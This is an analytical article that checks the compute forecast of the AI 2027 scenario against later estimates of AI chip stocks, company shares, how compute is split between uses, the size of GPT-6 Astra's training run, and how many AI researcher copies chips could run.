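| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | about 385,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 360,000 H100e | 209,000 |
| OpenAI, around the end of 2025 | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
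| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $30 or $40 billion | $50 billion (planned) |

The totals for the end of 2025 are close, partly because two errors canceled out. Dean overestimated the number of chips in 2024 but underestimated growth in 2025, expecting the stock to roughly double when it tripled. The figure of 16 million running chips assumes that a chip goes into use three months after its sale. With a six-month delay, the figure falls to 12 million.

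Dean's forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 also looks plausible. The running stock would have to grow 2.5-fold per year from 16 million, and Epoch AI expected it to roughly triple in 2026. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold each year. If that growth and the tripling of the total stock both continue through 2027, OpenAI's share will rise from 11 to 19 percent, almost exactly as Dean predicted.

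### Chips owned, rented and used

A company's share depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | part of Google's roughly 5 million |
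| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | part of Meta's 2.3 million, and some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, yet its AI lab may have had less available than OpenAI, which owned almost none. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Google and Meta also need many chips for recommendation systems. The five developers together used 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the capacity in operation. Smaller AI companies, openly released models, and systems for video, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

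OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converts this to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. If the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling, though, the total is only slightly above 1 million. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

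There is also no settled way to count chips that a cloud company uses to serve another company's models. Including the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 percent. OpenAI couldn't have moved these chips to research, so leaving them out makes more sense in a forecast of AI progress.

### Training, experiments, data and serving

Dean divides the leading company's computing as follows and calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast":

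| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The forecast's figures for 2024 already look wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development that year and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, or 7 percent of the combined total. Epoch AI says most of the remaining $4.5 billion in research and development spending went to experiments. GPT-4.5's final training run was probably the largest, using 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

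The two sets of categories don't match exactly. Dean's "training runs" may include trial runs and models that OpenAI never released, which Epoch counts as research. Epoch's figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over in its accounts. But 40 percent of the spending would be $2.7 billion, more than five times the estimate for final runs, and these uncertainties probably can't explain the whole difference.

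Two Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used figures that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of spending on research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, since experiments leave GPUs idle more often.

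Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about equally between research and inference. Dean expected only 30 percent to go to customers. Applying his percentages to OpenAI's actual total would therefore assign too much computing to training and too little to serving.

### The formula for a training run

The number of operations in a training run is:

C = N × P × u × T

N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each, u the MFU and T the length of the run in seconds. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many GPUs it used for training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg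 Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang added the type of GPU in a post on X, writing that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+" "Grace Blackwell NVLink72". He must have meant individual GPUs, probably GB200s. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took him to mean server racks, but 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs would amount to about 18 million H100e, more than all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025.

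Neither Huang nor OpenAI has published the length of the run or its MFU. Assuming 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and an MFU of 40 percent, the formula gives:

100,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^27 8-bit operations

The table shows how much the assumptions matter. It also includes two of the fictional models in *AI 2027*. Dean measures their training in 16-bit operations, each of which equals two 8-bit operations in the table.

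| Run | Hardware | Time | MFU | 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100,000 GB200s | 90 days | 40% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Astra, longer run | 100,000 GB200s | 180 days | 40% | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Astra, lower MFU | 100,000 GB200s | 90 days | 15% | 0.6 × 10^27 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 1.475 million H100e | 90 days | 40% | 9 × 10^27 |
| Agent-1 (forecast, to February 2026) | 648,000 H100e | 8 months | 30% | 8 × 10^27 |
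| Agent-2 (forecast, to March 2027) | 1.9 million H100e | 12 months | 30% | 40 × 10^27 |

The longer run is quite possible. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying on March 12, 2026, that the company was "training right now" in Abilene. That was almost six months before the release. The lower MFU is possible too, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time on rollouts, which are inference. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did its arithmetic in BF16, the run would have used half as many operations in each case.

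In the 90-day case, Astra's run is about a fifth the size of Agent-1's, even though Dean's forecasts of the world's chips and OpenAI's share were nearly right. The difference comes from how much of its computing capacity the company used, and for how long. Dean gets 648,000 H100e for Agent-1 by giving the company 9 percent of the world's 18 million H100e and allotting 40 percent of that to training. Astra's 100,000 GB200s equal 253,000 H100e, about 15 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

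Training compute also hasn't grown as fast as it used to. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI increased it about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which did not follow that pattern. At that rate, GPT-6 would have needed 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Dean estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the first two cases in the table are only 80 to 160 times GPT-4's total.

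OpenAI could soon attempt a bigger run. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that 400,000 more GPUs are coming. Epoch's November estimate for the Abilene site, 1.02 million H100e, equals about 400,000 GB200s, so Huang may have meant the site's total rather than an addition to it. A 90-day run on 400,000 GB200s would perform 6.2 × 10^27 operations, still less than the forecast for Agent-1.

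### How many AI workers the chips could run

In *AI 2027*, a company speeds up its research by running hundreds of thousands of AI systems as researchers. Dean estimates how many there are from memory bandwidth instead of H100e, because they spend most of their time in decode. The forecast assumes that by 2027 the leading company will have its own inference chip, with 60 times the area of an H100, 100 times its arithmetic speed, 720 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 17.8 TB of memory.

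Suppose each of these chips runs a model with 10 trillion 4-bit parameters, which take up 5 TB. Dean reserves another 11 TB for KV caches, enough for 440 copies with about 20,000 tokens each. Every decode step reads both, or 16 TB, so each copy produces 45 tokens per second, and 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies. The company could make the copies faster by spreading the model over ten chips and running only ten copies on each group. The 1,000 chips would then run only 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens per second.

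Both results are probably too optimistic. With 440 copies, one step takes 8.8 × 10^15 operations if the model uses all its parameters for every token. At the chip's 8-bit speed, this takes 44 ms, twice as long as reading the memory. The chip could finish the operations in the time it takes to read the memory only if it used 4-bit arithmetic at full peak speed.

The figure of 1,350 tokens per second leaves out the time the ten chips spend exchanging results. Dean's model has 250 layers. With three exchanges per layer at 0.2 microseconds each, as the LIMINAL study assumes for small groups of chips, the speed falls to about 1,100 tokens per second. At 1.5 microseconds per exchange, it falls to about 540.

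For early 2027, Dean chooses a middle option of 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second, using 6 percent of the company's computing power. By the end of the year, he forecasts 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. The growth comes partly from more chips and partly from a much smaller model, with 2 trillion parameters, that he assumes will be more capable than the earlier one.

It is too early to say whether the chip assumption is right. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, and Brockman told Stratechery that the company used its own model to optimize the design, much as Dean expected. But in March 2026 OpenAI said that its training clusters and most of its inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs, as 许 reports in *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！*. Even its fastest service doesn't always need special hardware. OpenAI used Cerebras chips for the Ultrafast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it runs Astra's on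 Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. On Nvidia's own blog, Harris (2026) says in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Astra's Ultrafast mode is up to eight times faster than the standard one.

### Largest cluster, research compute or serving capacity?

Predicting the largest pretraining run requires knowing the size of the largest connected cluster. Dean applied this reasoning to 2024, when OpenAI's other chips were probably in data centers whose links were too slow for them to join a run on 100,000 H100s. Total research compute is more useful for predicting how quickly a company will find better training methods, because most experiments are separate jobs that can run at different sites. The number of AI workers a company can run depends on its serving capacity, including memory and bandwidth, which it can also spread over many sites.

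*AI 2027* relies on all three figures, but the largest cluster hardly matters by the end of the scenario. In late 2027 the leading company uses 15 million H100e, of which 35 percent, or about 5.3 million, goes to experiments. Pretraining uses only 5 percent of the compute allotted to training, or 150,000 H100e, which is less than OpenAI used for Astra. Dean expects experiments to become the bottleneck because AI researchers will have more ideas than the company can test.

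AI 2027's forecast of AI progress depends mostly on assumptions other than its compute forecast. During 2027, the computing used to run AI researchers grows 2.5-fold, from 400,000 to 1 million H100e, while the scenario's multiplier for the speed of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000. Nearly all of that rise must come from more capable models and better methods, so even a perfect chip forecast would not confirm the multiplier.

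Researchers disagree about which kind of computing deserves the most attention:

- **Final runs and experiments together:** Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, argues that larger sites let companies increase both. The title refers to the number of such runs per month. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 by the end of 2027.
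- **Experiments:** Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost is in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result far more cheaply. The largest cluster would then give its owner less of a lasting lead.
- **Total supply:** In its May article, Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, their growth will depend on how fast the world can make more.
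- **Regional shares:** Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends Dean's projections to 2031 and argues that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI computing would be harder to cut off from AI models.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 and the size of the Astra run both suggest that total research compute is a better guide to a company's effort than the size of its largest cluster. Large runs may still matter. OpenAI may have used only 15 percent of its fleet for Astra because it couldn't connect more GPUs at one site, in which case a larger cluster could have produced a better model.

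*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, finds that progress in 2025 was 58 to 66 percent as fast as the scenario described. At about that pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group thinks the takeoff could take longer because it expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, though AI that speeds up research could offset some of the delay.
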